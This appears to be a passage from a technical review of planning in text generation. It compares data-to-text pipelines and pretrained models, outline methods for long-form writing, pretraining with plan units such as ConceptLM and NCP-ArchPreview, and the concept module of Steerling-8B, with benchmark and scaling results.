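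### Pretraining overtakes the planners

Kale and Rastogi (2020), in *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks*, dropped the stages. They started from T5, a family of Transformers that Google had trained on web text and on tasks such as translation and summarization, none of which involved writing from structured data. They wrote each set of triples as one string of text and fine-tuned T5 on WebNLG, continuing its training for a short time.

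Kale and Rastogi compared T5 with DualEnc, the leading system at the time. DualEnc has a planner, a network that treats the triples as a graph and predicts their order, and a separate recurrent network that writes the text. Training the planner requires extra annotations of the correct order, which they describe as potentially expensive and slow to obtain. T5-Large, with 770 million parameters, scored 57.1 BLEU on the full test set, compared with 51.4 for DualEnc. On unseen domains, T5-Large scored 52.8 and DualEnc scored 36.7.

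Human judges found a similar difference in 500 test examples. On familiar domains, they rated 92% of T5-Large's texts and 89% of DualEnc's as accurate. On unfamiliar domains, the figures were 90% for T5-Large and 66% for DualEnc.

Model size mattered as well as pretraining. T5-Small, with 60 million parameters, scored 38.8 on unseen domains, about the same as the 2019 Transformer pipeline. T5-Base, with 220 million, scored 49.4. But the version with three billion parameters scored slightly below T5-Large.

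### What the T5 result leaves open

The comparison between DualEnc and T5 changes both planning and pretraining. Unlike DualEnc, T5 had no plan and was pretrained on a vast amount of English text.

DualEnc's mistakes point to its lack of pretraining. Given the christening date of the ship Aidastella, it wrote that the ship "was inaugurated" on that day. For a singer called Andra whose genre is rhythm and blues, it wrote "Andra singer is rhythm and blues." Each of these inputs contains a single triple, so the planner had nothing to order, and the errors must have come from the writing network's choice of words.

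Planning scores for PlanEnc, a closely related system from the researchers who built DualEnc, support the same explanation. PlanEnc predicts the order of the triples before writing. *Plan-then-Generate* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2021) reports that PlanEnc's planner matched human plans 63% of the time on familiar domains and 61% on unfamiliar ones. But the BLEU score of the finished text fell from 64.42 to 38.23.

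Pretrained models outperformed planning pipelines on WebNLG, but this doesn't show that a plan makes a pretrained model worse. Testing that requires comparing the same pretrained model with and without a plan.

### Plans inside pretrained models

Su and colleagues ran this test with a planner that uses BERT, a pretrained network that encodes text, to predict a list of relation names in the order in which they should appear. BART, a pretrained network that generates text, then writes the sentence from both the list and the data. Because BART could generate the sentence from the data alone, they added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards texts for resembling the reference and following the planned order.

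Changing the plan changes the text in a predictable way. For the astronaut Alan Bean, a plan that started with nationality and birthplace produced a text beginning "Alan Bean is a US national who was born in Wheeler, Texas," while one that started with his selection by NASA produced a text beginning "Alan Bean was selected by NASA in 1963 as a test pilot."

The WebNLG scores can now be put side by side:

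| System | Explicit plan | Pretrained on general text | BLEU, all | BLEU, seen | BLEU, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end GRU | No | No | 33.5 | 57.2 | 6.3 |
| Transformer pipeline | Yes | No | 51.7 | 56.4 | 38.9 |
| DualEnc | Yes | No | 51.4 | 63.4 | 36.7 |
| T5-Large | No | Yes | 57.1 | 63.9 | 52.8 |
| Plan-then-Generate | Yes | Yes | 60.5 | 65.4 | 54.5 |

The system with both a plan and pretraining scores highest, but BART and T5 are different models, so the last two rows don't isolate the effect of the plan. Su and colleagues isolated it on ToTTo, a larger dataset of Wikipedia tables with one-sentence descriptions. A predicted plan raised BART's BLEU score from 47.50 to 48.53, and from 48.10 to 49.10 when both versions used reinforcement learning. Supplying the plan of the human reference text raised the score to 54.43, but this is partly circular, because that plan gives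 the model the human writer's ordering of the facts, which BLEU rewards.

Su and colleagues also emphasise that their system, with 140 million parameters, roughly matched a 2.8-billion-parameter version of T5 on ToTTo. But BART with no plan was already within a point of the larger model on the validation data. Extra size evidently brought little on this task, so the match does not show that a plan can replace a twentyfold increase in size.

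Planning left text quality the same or slightly better, and people could use the plan to steer the output. Human judges scored how well the text followed the plan on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.74 for predicted plans, nearly the same as for the human reference texts, and 1.55 for plans shuffled into an unusual order. Planning required a second network and a more complicated training procedure.

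Readable plans are also unusually easy to produce in data-to-text generation. The relations already have names such as "birthplace" and "occupation", so the planner only has to select and arrange them. The tables in Rudin's argument have the same advantage. In open-ended writing, the model isn't given a list of things to mention.

A plan in ordinary language avoids this problem. *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (2022) uses a plan made of questions and answers that the text should cover. For the invented passage about Ada Brandt, it might begin "Where was she born? Lucerne." Models using these plans produced more informative texts on three datasets than models without a planning step, and a reader could trace an error in the text back to the plan. *Text-Blueprint* (Huot, Maynez and colleagues, 2023) is a browser demonstration of the idea in which users edit the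 questions and answers to change a summary.

The overview *Natural Language Generation* (2025) describes end-to-end generation as a drastic simplification, in which one model handles all the steps implicitly. Explicit stages survive where a plausible but invalid statement would do harm. *EpiNarrate* (2026) presents a system that writes reports on epidemic forecasts under different scenarios. The system works out how the scenarios relate to each other, generates candidate facts under rules that exclude invalid comparisons, and then selects the interesting ones. The purpose of these stages is to prevent errors, though they also let people check the system's work.

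### Do outlines still help current models write?

Today's chat models can write an outline on request, so planning before a long text no longer requires a special architecture. It is less clear whether planning improves the text, because many experiments compare systems that differ in more than whether they use a plan.

*LongEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest gains. Models had to reconstruct research papers, either in one go or section by section. GPT-4o's overall score rose from 61 to 82 with the section-by-section method, which the paper calls plan-based. But both versions received the same content plan, which a model had extracted from the original paper, so the experiment compares two ways of writing from a plan. The overall score averages three measures, and GPT-4o's score for reaching the required length rose from 21 to 93. That change alone added 24 points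 to the average, more than the whole gain. Its score for following the plan rose only from 82 to 87.

Song (2026), in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, compared four outlining methods with three simpler ones, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for all of them. The outlining methods did clearly better when the judge scored the outlines themselves, with averages from 3.55 to 4.36 out of 5. The simpler methods scored between 2.76 and 3.03. For the finished texts the advantage mostly disappeared:

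| Method | Calls to the model | Finished text, HANNA scale | Finished text, WriteJudge scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, no outline | 1 | 6.07 | 6.70 |
| SuperWriter | 4–5 | 6.50 | 6.61 |
| StoryWriter | 3–5 | 5.74 | 6.19 |
| CogWriter | 2 | 5.69 | 6.00 |
| Dome | 1 or more | 5.57 | 6.08 |

HANNA and WriteJudge are sets of criteria for rating writing, both scored here out of 10. When the task covered a whole book, where planning should matter most, the single call scored higher than all four outlining methods on both scales. This is weak evidence: Song scored finished texts for only six sources, the differences are smaller than the variation between texts, and the same model wrote and judged them. The methods also had to work from an existing text instead of a request, and Song ran two of them with important parts switched off. The experiment shows that a better outline need not lead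 to a better text, but it can't establish that outlines are useless.

Planning can also make results worse. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) tested a prompt that makes models plan a text's structure and count words to reach a requested length. For stories, five of the six models came closer to the target with an ordinary prompt. The method was more useful for summaries, where the model condenses existing content.

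In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that when reasoning models think before a writing task, they mostly set subgoals, which is a kind of planning. Turning this thinking on raised Qwen3-8B's score from 71.2 to 71.8 on a writing benchmark and from 86.8 to 96.4 on a set of mathematics problems. In mathematics, the models also checked their work and went back when something failed, which they rarely did when writing. Liu and colleagues then trained the model on examples of criticising and revising drafts, followed by reinforcement learning. It scored 83.8, compared with 78.4 for reinforcement learning without those examples. This suggests that a strong model gains more from revising a draft than from planning it.

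Training may nevertheless make planning more useful than prompting does. In *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), a model that had to think before writing scored lower than one that answered directly at the start of reinforcement learning, but higher by the end. Its thinking also grew longer during training. The scores came from the same automatic reward model that was used as the training target, so they are not independent evidence of better writing.

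Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, went furthest in training a model to plan. They had other models summarise about 6,000 public-domain books at the level of scenes, chapters and the whole book, then trained their model to write the summaries first and the book afterwards. This removes the annotation cost that Kale and Rastogi objected to in DualEnc, since models produce the plans for training. The summaries are short bullet points, which an editor could read in minutes.

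Zierstek and colleagues report that their model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality. The comparison doesn't measure what the plan contributed, because the model had also trained on thousands of human novels. The text can also depart from the plan, so an editor who approved the plan would still have to check the chapters against it. Zierstek and colleagues list closer adherence to the prompt and the plan as future work and describe consistency over long texts as a remaining challenge.

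## Pretraining experiments with explicit plan units

Most of the data-to-text comparisons changed both the plan and the network. Pretraining experiments can better separate their effects, because researchers can train two networks on the same text, give only one of them plan units, and compare the losses at equal compute. In recent experiments the network with plan units usually has the lower loss, but it is harder to establish how much of the improvement comes from planning.

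### Planning a sentence as a single vector

In 2024, researchers at Meta introduced the Large Concept Model, which predicts text one sentence at a time. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) describes its method. A separate network called SONAR, which stays frozen while the main model trains, represents each sentence as a single vector, or *embedding*. The main model takes the embeddings of the sentences so far and predicts the next one, which a decoder turns into words. For example, after "Ada Brandt was born in Lucerne in 1931", the model might predict the embedding of a sentence about her studies.

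The predicted vector is close to a binding plan, since the decoder produces the words from it. People can also read the plan once it is decoded into ordinary language. But the decoded text is the output sentence itself, so reading the plan tells a monitor little more than reading the output.

The frozen space also fits badly with Sutton's advice. An earlier training run fixed what a sentence vector can represent, and the main model can't change that to make prediction easier. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland add that extra sentence-level objectives have a mixed record in pretraining. BERT's developers trained it to judge whether one sentence followed another in the original text, and later researchers found that dropping this task could improve results. More recent designs learn their plan space together with the rest of the network.

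### How NCP-ArchPreview plans four tokens ahead

NCP-ArchPreview, which a team from Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University released in September 2026, has 8.9 billion parameters and saw 5.73 trillion tokens in pretraining. The team calls it the largest demonstration of its kind to date. The model learns by *next-concept prediction*, in which it predicts a representation of the next group of tokens as well as the next token. The team divided the layers of OLMo-3-7B into an encoder and a decoder of 16 layers each, and put the eight planning layers, which it calls the concept module, between them. For the fourth group of tokens in the Ada Brandt passage, "in Zurich. From", the model works as follows:

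1. The encoder turns each of the first 12 tokens into a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.
2. A pooling step averages the hidden states in each group of four. The average, again 4,096 numbers, is what the team calls a concept.
3. The concept module takes the first three concepts and gives a probability to each of the 128 entries in each of the 32 codebooks. An entry is a vector of 128 numbers. The module averages the entries in each codebook, weighted by their probabilities, and joins the 32 averages end to end into a predicted concept of 4,096 numbers.
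4. The model adds the predicted concept to the hidden states at the four positions from which it predicts "in", "Zurich", the full stop and "From".
5. The decoder predicts these four tokens one at a time from the combined states.

The forecast uses only the first 12 tokens, so it can't leak the words that the decoder has to predict. The team uses "concept" to mean an average of four hidden states, which need not correspond to an idea that a person could name.

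Training minimises three losses at once:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCP}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{VQ}}$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss. The second measures how far each predicted concept $\hat{c}_m$ is from the real one, $c_m$, which the encoder produces once it has processed the group. For a text with $M$ groups,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCP}} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=2}^{M} \lVert \hat{c}_m - c_m \rVert^2$$

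The third term moves the codebook entries towards the concepts that the encoder produces, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the two added terms. The second term updates the prediction but not the target, because otherwise the encoder could lower the loss by making its hidden states easier to predict and less informative.

NCP-ArchPreview also changes how information moves between layers. Each layer in an ordinary network adds its result to a single running total, whereas each layer here can combine the states of all earlier layers in its module using learned weights. Other connections carry the internal states of the encoder and the concept module directly into the decoder. The team calls these hierarchical residual connections. They affect both the size of the gain and whether the plan constrains the output, though they are not specific to planning.

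### Results at full scale

The team compared its model with the released OLMo-3-7B after pretraining and again after mid-training on another 100 billion tokens from a different mixture. The model's loss was 0.091 lower after pretraining and 0.027 lower after mid-training. It reached OLMo-3-7B's final loss after 51.3% of the tokens in pretraining and 66.2% in mid-training.

Benchmark scores, in percent, improved less evenly:

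| Benchmarks | OLMo-3-7B, stage 1 | NCP, stage 1 | OLMo-3-7B, stage 2 | NCP, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 | 46.59 | 49.04 | 56.98 | 57.57 |
| Mathematics | 20.79 | 24.54 | 55.63 | 57.39 |
| Code | 25.15 | 27.79 | 39.42 | 38.77 |
| Science, multiple choice | 84.47 | 86.93 | 89.65 | 88.67 |
| Everyday reasoning, multiple choice | 70.08 | 74.71 | 76.85 | 77.76 |

The average advantage fell from 2.45 points to 0.59. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 5.99 points to 3.34. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, a lead of 4.28 points became a deficit of 3.69. The team's explanation is that only about 10% of the second-stage text is code, so a model that fits the whole mixture better can still get worse at code. The published second-stage scores closely match those of the best-scoring of the three configurations the team tried, so the 0.59 points may slightly overstate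 the advantage.

The team's checkpoints show that the first-stage improvement in loss came with an improvement in ability. After 700,000 of more than 1.3 million training steps, the model's benchmark average was already 46.84, just above the final score of OLMo-3-7B. But on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge not included in the average, it scored 40.28 after the first stage, compared with 48.49 for OLMo-3-7B.

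NCP-ArchPreview matched OLMo-3-7B's final loss with about half the tokens. It uses 6% more compute per token, so its compute multiplier is about 0.55. But the comparison favours any larger network, and NCP-ArchPreview has about a quarter more parameters. OLMo-3-7B saw about 800 tokens per parameter, 40 times the Chinchilla ratio, and a model this small for its data gains much more from extra parameters than from extra text. Under the Chinchilla formula as refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, a plain network with 8.9 billion parameters would also match the smaller model's final loss after about half the tokens. The same formula predicts that the extra parameters would lower the final loss by only about 0.013, much less than the measured gap of 0.091. So size may explain the token saving, but probably not the whole gap in loss.

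The training recipe might explain some of the rest. The team trained most of NCP-ArchPreview's parameters with Muon, a recent optimizer (the rule that turns the loss into parameter updates). It adopted OLMo-3's learning-rate schedule but doesn't report which optimizer produced the released OLMo-3 model. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), that model was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, slightly more than NCP-ArchPreview, so NCP-ArchPreview did not benefit from more data.

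### The matched baselines

The controlled runs avoid these problems because every network used the same recipe. Each run covered the first 200 billion tokens, about 3.5% of the full amount. NCP-ArchPreview had a clearly lower loss than the plain 34-layer network, which matches its compute. Its loss was close to, but not lower than, that of the plain 40-layer network, which matches its size, and it used 85% as much compute as that network.

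Measured by compute, then, the plan units were worth adding. They would be less attractive to a developer limited mainly by memory, who would have to store 40 layers of parameters to get slightly less than the performance of a plain 40-layer network. The team also notes that its compute figures leave out the memory traffic caused by the new connections, so running the model may take more resources than the figures suggest.

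The claimed 1.74-fold gain in efficiency comes from separate experiments, in which the team searched for the best model size and amount of data at five compute budgets between $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ operations. The full pretraining run used roughly $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ by the $6ND$ rule, or about 2,600 times the largest budget. With the two exponents from the earlier example, a multiplier of 0.57 would grow to almost 1.2 over that increase in compute. There is no sign of this in the full run, but it lacks a matched baseline.

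### How much of the gain comes from planning

To find out what each part contributes, the team added the parts to the plain network one at a time and trained each version on the same 200 billion tokens. The concept module lowered the loss, and adding the residual connections and then the concept loss each lowered it further. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* presents this comparison only as curves, but two smaller experiments provide numbers.

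In the first, the team trained versions with about a billion parameters on 150 billion tokens. Adding the residual connections reduced the loss from 2.2588 to 2.2265. The connections inside each module, which an ordinary language model could use just as well, accounted for 0.0273 of that 0.0323 reduction.

The second experiment gave the plain network those connections too. The team compared four models at the scale of OLMo-3-3B (about three billion parameters) over 150 billion tokens. Two of them also used multi-token prediction, in which an extra layer predicts the token two places ahead. This is a rival way to make a model look further ahead without a plan unit.

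| Model | Average loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-3B with residual connections | 2.3805 | baseline |
| The same, with multi-token prediction | 2.3739 | +15.55% |
| NCP-ArchPreview | 2.3707 | −0.57% |
| NCP-ArchPreview, with multi-token prediction | 2.3664 | +14.98% |

The concept module and its objective beat multi-token prediction while using much less compute, which is good evidence for planning in groups. But the gain over the plain network is only 0.0098, or 0.4% of the loss. Using the exponent of −0.060 from Madsen and colleagues, that is equivalent to about 7% more compute, whereas the gain from the residual connections was equivalent to about 27% more in the billion-parameter test. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in size and the three-billion figures average over the whole run, including the early steps, when the concept module had learned little. Even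 so, a large part of the advantage over plain OLMo-3 probably comes from better connections between layers.

The module and the objective also contribute separately. The evidence comes from ConceptLM, the direct predecessor of NCP-ArchPreview. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes ConceptLM models trained at sizes from 70 million to 1.5 billion parameters. ConceptLM also groups four tokens and mixes codebook entries, but its concept module has only two layers. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the architecture of a 160-million-parameter model and changed only the losses. They report *perplexity*, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

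| Training losses | Perplexity on web text | Average accuracy, nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 12.64 | 39.6 |
| Next token and codebook | 12.62 | 39.8 |
| Next token and next concept | 13.21 | 39.5 |
| All three | 12.64 | 40.3 |

Training with all three losses gave the same perplexity on web text as training with the next-token loss alone, but it raised average accuracy by 0.7 points and lowered average perplexity over four text collections from 69.28 to 68.13. Using the concept loss without the codebook loss made perplexity worse, presumably because nothing then directly trained the codebooks to match the encoder's states.

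Liu and colleagues also compared ConceptLM with ContextLM, an earlier design that processes groups of tokens in a similar way but has no concept vocabulary. They reused the designs of GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of openly available models. ConceptLM usually did slightly better than ContextLM. On the text that the models trained on, the largest GPT-2 version of ConceptLM reached a perplexity of 14.40, against 14.60 for ContextLM. The largest Pythia version did slightly worse, with 8.70 against 8.67.

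Hanna and Ameisen attribute patchy planning to next-token training, which they say doesn't push models to look ahead. If so, an objective that covers four tokens at once should help considerably, but the improvement so far is real but small. Most of ConceptLM's advantage comes from layers that process a shorter sequence, and those layers remain if a developer deletes the concept loss. Deleting it would remove the step that makes the vector an explicit forecast.

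### Whether the gain shrinks with scale

ConceptLM also provides the best evidence on model size, since Liu and colleagues trained seven sizes in two families, the GPT-2 versions on 8 billion tokens and the Pythia versions on 300 billion. The table gives perplexity on the training distribution, and the last column gives the difference in loss, calculated from the perplexities.

| Plain model | Plain | Plain with two extra layers | ConceptLM | Loss advantage over plain |
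|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 22.04 | 21.22 | 20.56 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2, 355M | 17.97 | 17.67 | 16.81 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2, 774M | 16.01 | 15.89 | 15.20 | 0.052 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 14.99 | 14.94 | 14.40 | 0.040 |
| Pythia, 70M | 18.27 | n/a | 15.00 | 0.197 |
| Pythia, 160M | 12.56 | n/a | 10.93 | 0.139 |
| Pythia, 410M | 8.88 | n/a | 8.70 | 0.020 |

ConceptLM's advantage over the plain model shrinks as models grow, and in the Pythia family it nearly disappears. This is consistent with Sutton's argument, but it could also happen because ConceptLM adds two layers to every model, and two layers make much more difference to a small network than to a large one. Against GPT-2 models with two extra ordinary layers, the advantage is 0.032, 0.050, 0.044 and 0.037 from the smallest to the largest, with no clear trend. There are no such controls for Pythia.

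Liu and colleagues estimate that their method needs 81% of the standard compute to match their largest plain GPT-2 model. In a 160-million-parameter model, they found that going from two to ten concept layers lowered perplexity from 12.64 to 12.32, while going from two to ten extra ordinary layers lowered it only from 12.77 to 12.73. NCP-ArchPreview builds on this result by using an eight-layer concept module.

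In the largest ConceptLM test, Liu and colleagues added concept layers to Llama-3.1-8B, an existing model with eight billion parameters, and continued its training for 9.6 billion tokens. The resulting model averaged 47.6 over four benchmarks, compared with 47.5 for a copy that received the same extra training without new layers and 47.2 for one with two extra ordinary layers. These differences are too small to mean much. The test was also hard, because new layers have to fit in with representations the model has already formed. But the version with concept layers trained in 71 hours, compared with 80 for the one with ordinary layers, and was 13% faster on a question-answering test.

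Speed is thus a second reason for developers to adopt these units. The NCP team also tested them in *speculative decoding*, where a small drafting network proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. Giving the drafter the concept module's state raised the average number of tokens accepted per round from 5.93 to 6.18, with almost no added overhead.

### Sentences or fixed groups

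Both Shanghai designs cut the text every four tokens, regardless of where sentences end. Dynamic Large Concept Models, which the NCP team cites as related work, let the boundaries vary with the input. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland tested whole sentences as the units in a model called Thought Gestalt.

Their model processes one sentence at a time, compressing each finished sentence into a single vector and storing it in a memory that holds the latest 40. While writing a sentence, the model can attend to that sentence's earlier tokens and to the memory, but not to the words of previous sentences. Only the next-token loss on later sentences trains the vectors, so the model learns to store whatever helps predict what comes next. Blocking this training signal raised perplexity from 29.8 to 35.0 on a 30-million-token training set.

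These vectors are not strictly plan units, because each one describes a sentence that the model has already written. But the experiment does test a bottleneck, since all the model's information about earlier sentences has to pass through the vectors. With 85 million parameters, the model still beat a GPT-2 model of the same size at every amount of data between 12 and 50 million tokens. At 50 million, its perplexity was 23.2, against 24.0 for GPT-2. GPT-2 would need about 5–8% more text to catch up. In a separate series of models with up to 21 million parameters, GPT-2 would need 33–42% more parameters to catch up.

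When Borazjanizadeh and McClelland used fixed runs of 25, 50 or 75 tokens as units instead of sentences, perplexity at 50 million tokens rose to between 24.2 and 24.7, no better than GPT-2. This doesn't necessarily count against four-token groups, because the Shanghai models keep the original words available and the fixed-run version did not.

The Thought Gestalt experiments also tested GPT-2 with sentence boundaries marked by special tokens in the text. The markers lowered perplexity from 38.1 to 36.6 with 20 million training tokens, but only from 24.0 to 23.7 with 50 million. This is a small-scale example of Sutton's premise that supplied structure stops helping as training grows. Thought Gestalt kept its advantage over this range, with a fitted exponent for data of 0.152 against GPT-2's 0.149. But NCP-ArchPreview trained on over 100,000 times as much text, so these results are weak evidence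 of what would happen at that scale.

The bottleneck made exact recall worse. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland gave the models a sentence such as "The son of Michael is John" and asked them to complete it a second time. GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability because it could copy the words, whereas Thought Gestalt had to recover the name from a compressed vector. When the question was reversed to "The father of John is", Thought Gestalt improved about twice as fast as GPT-2 with more data. It still favored the wrong name at 50 million tokens, but its bias against the correct answer had fallen from about 2.5 to 1.1 on a logarithmic scale.

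### What a reader would get from these plans

On the three properties of a plan from the first section, these designs compare as follows:

| Design | Who sets the unit | Can people read it? | Must the output follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Concept Model | Designers chose sentences, and a frozen network defines the vectors | Yes, once decoded, but it is then the output itself | Yes |
| ConceptLM | Designers chose four tokens, and the model learns the codes | No, the codes have no labels | No |
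| NCP-ArchPreview | Designers chose four tokens, and the model learns the codes | No, the codes have no labels | No |
| Thought Gestalt | A program splits the text into sentences, and the model learns the vectors | No, the vectors have no labels | Not a forecast, but later text depends on it |

The plan units that help performance are the unreadable ones, and labels alone wouldn't make them readable. NCP-ArchPreview has $32 \times 128 = 4{,}096$ codebook entries, far fewer than the 33,000 named concepts of Madsen and colleagues, but each entry describes only a 32nd part of a hidden state. A forecast blends entries from all 32 codebooks, which allow $128^{32}$ combinations (about $10^{67}$) even if the model picks a single entry from each. A reader who learned that one entry becomes more likely before place names might still be unable to tell what the whole mixture predicts.

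The units are also very short. A plan that covers four tokens gives a monitor about three words' notice. A unit such as "in Zurich. From" doesn't correspond to a topic such as "her education" or "her main post". To see where a paragraph is going, a person would have to combine many of these forecasts, and the model makes each one only when it reaches that point in the text.

Information can bypass the plan through the residual connections as well as through each token's own hidden state. The residual connections carry the concept module's internal states to the decoder without passing them through the codebooks, so even a complete dictionary of the codebooks would miss part of what the decoder receives from the planning layers.

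The NCP team did show that the plan influences the output. It trained only the codebooks and the prediction heads, which compute the probabilities, and froze the rest of the model. The trained parts have 17 million of the model's 8.9 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, the average score rose from 30.56 to 34.83. LoRA, a common method that adds a small set of new parameters to a model, reached 33.71 with the same number of trainable parameters. On TriviaQA, training the codebooks raised the score from 40.28 to 49.47, while LoRA reached 57.76. The team suggests that the model stores facts mainly in the frozen layers. So the planning path can steer the model noticeably, but some of the output depends on parts of the model that the path can't change.

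Nobody seems to have measured how inspectable any of these plans are. The NCP team reports no test of whether people can interpret its codes, and the main experiments on ConceptLM and Thought Gestalt don't include one either. Cornille and colleagues came closest by counting how often a sentence matched its planned type, but people could at least partly name their units. Researchers could run basic tests on existing models. They could replace the predicted concept with one from another text, as Ma and Rui did with hidden states, and see whether the words change to match. They could also check whether a person or a second model can predict anything about the next few words from the codebook weights. NCP-ArchPreview is a good candidate for these tests because the team has released its weights, including a checkpoint for every 100,000 steps of pretraining.

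## Pretraining experiments that force representations to be readable

Someone would have to work out the meanings of the codes in NCP-ArchPreview after training. A developer can instead fix the meanings first and then train a network to use them. This constrains the network more than an unlabelled plan does, so it may reduce capability even where unlabelled plan units save compute. The largest test so far is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. Madsen and colleagues built it at Guide Labs, which also offers the model through its own product, and nearly all the evidence about any loss of capability comes from them.

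### How the concept module works

Steerling-8B is a *diffusion language model*, trained to restore tokens in a text that have been replaced with a mask marker. To write, it starts with a block of 64 masks, predicts a token for each, keeps only its most confident prediction, and repeats until the block is full. Then it starts the next block. Madsen and colleagues preferred this to ordinary left-to-right writing partly because a concept usually spans several tokens.

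The concept module sits between the network's last hidden state, $h$, and the layer that turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. At each position it works as follows:

1. A small network gives each of 33,732 named concepts an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the module adds up these vectors, weighted by their activations, to get $\hat{k}$.
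2. Another small network does the same for 101,196 concepts without names, which the model finds for itself. Their sum is $\hat{u}$.
3. The module subtracts both sums from $h$. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is the residual channel.
4. The output layer multiplies the total by a vector $W_y$ for each token $y$ to get that token's score, $\ell_y$.

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \ell_y = \bar{h} \cdot W_y = a_y + b_y + r_y$$

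Here $a_y$, $b_y$ and $r_y$ are the parts of the score that come from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual channel. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the first two parts split exactly into contributions from single concepts. When the model writes "chemistry" in the Brandt passage, a reader might see that a concept such as "university education" added 2.1 to that word's score. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at any position, so the list is short enough to look through.

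Because $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts miss, the three parts always add up to $h$, and the module doesn't change the finished model's output when all three are kept. Training constrains the model in three ways. A concept loss rewards it for activating the right named concepts. Dropout randomly blanks 10% of the residual channel in pretraining and 30% in mid-training, so the network can't rely on that channel. Training also replaces the model's own named activations with the correct labels, always at the start of pretraining and half the time later on. Any loss of capability in the finished model therefore comes from how these pressures changed what the network learned.

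### A module that stays the same size

The module grows much more slowly than the rest of the network, as the sizes in the scaling study by Madsen and colleagues show:

| Network without the module | Parameters in the module | Module's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2 million | 74 million | 89% |
| 86.5 million | 104 million | 55% |
| 780 million | 174 million | 18% |
| 5.7 billion | 313 million | 5% |

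The concepts take up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and its developers expect that share to fall below 1% in the largest models. That holds only if the list of concepts stays the same length, but they hope eventually to have millions. Each named concept needs two vectors as long as the hidden state. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a million named concepts would need about 8.2 billion parameters, as many as the rest of Steerling-8B. Compression could reduce this, as it already does for the unnamed concepts.

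### Where the names come from

No list of readable concepts existed that covered a whole pretraining corpus, so Madsen and colleagues built one with a system they call Atlas:

- Mistral-Small-3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters, read 44 million short stretches of text, or chunks, and wrote 10 to 15 tags for each. This produced about 14 million distinct tags.
- An algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters. About 17,000 of them failed a check for coherence.
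- Mistral-Small named the clusters that passed, and several rounds of merging removed near-duplicates.
- A network with 0.6 billion parameters learned to assign the final labels, then labelled 11 billion chunks containing 1.5 trillion tokens.

They don't report the total compute for Atlas, but it can be roughly estimated. Reading text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the last step needed around $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or 2.4% of the $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ they used to train Steerling-8B. Tagging the initial sample would add about $3 \times 10^{20}$, not counting prompts and output, if its chunks average about 136 tokens, as in the full corpus. Labelling therefore takes little compute compared with training. Designing and checking the list of concepts probably takes more resources than the labelling compute, and adding a concept later would presumably mean labelling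 the text again and training further.

The names are fairly good. Nine people saw only the most characteristic words for each concept in a sample of 100. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and an incoherent list in 17%. In a blind comparison on 34 of the concepts, raters gave the Atlas names 3.98 out of 5 for fit and names written by other people 3.50. The labels fit particular pieces of text less well. A language model judged the relevance of the 0.6-billion-parameter network's labels on new text and gave them an average of 2.94 out of 5.

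### The scaling study

To measure how much the concept module hurts performance, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models on the same web text: ordinary left-to-right models, diffusion models, and a version of each with the module. They trained each family at four compute budgets, with four to six network sizes per budget. They fitted a curve to find the best size at each budget, then fitted a power law to the four best losses. They estimated the loss floor with a separate fit to all the runs.

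| Family | Loss exponent (90% interval) | Loss floor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with module | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with module | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Losses are comparable only within each pair, because a diffusion model's loss is an estimate that depends on the method used. For the same plain diffusion models, the fitted loss floor ranged from 1.91 to 3.35 depending on the method.

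From these fits they conclude that the module causes a "small, fixed per-backbone offset". Their analysis never gives the offset as a single number, either as a gap in loss or as a compute multiplier. It is also unclear what the offset applies to, because they sometimes describe it as a shift in the exponents. A constant percentage gap in loss would leave the exponents equal, but in both pairs the exponents differ by more than the intervals allow. A constant shift in the exponents would make that percentage gap change as compute increases.

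For every tenfold increase in compute, the concept models' loss falls by an extra 2.3% compared with the plain models in the left-to-right pair, and by an extra 4.3% in the diffusion pair. Madsen and colleagues don't predict that this trend will continue until the concept models overtake the plain ones. They attribute the steeper slopes to the smallest networks, where the module is bigger than the rest of the network and raises the loss. As the networks grow, this effect shrinks and the gap in loss closes quickly.

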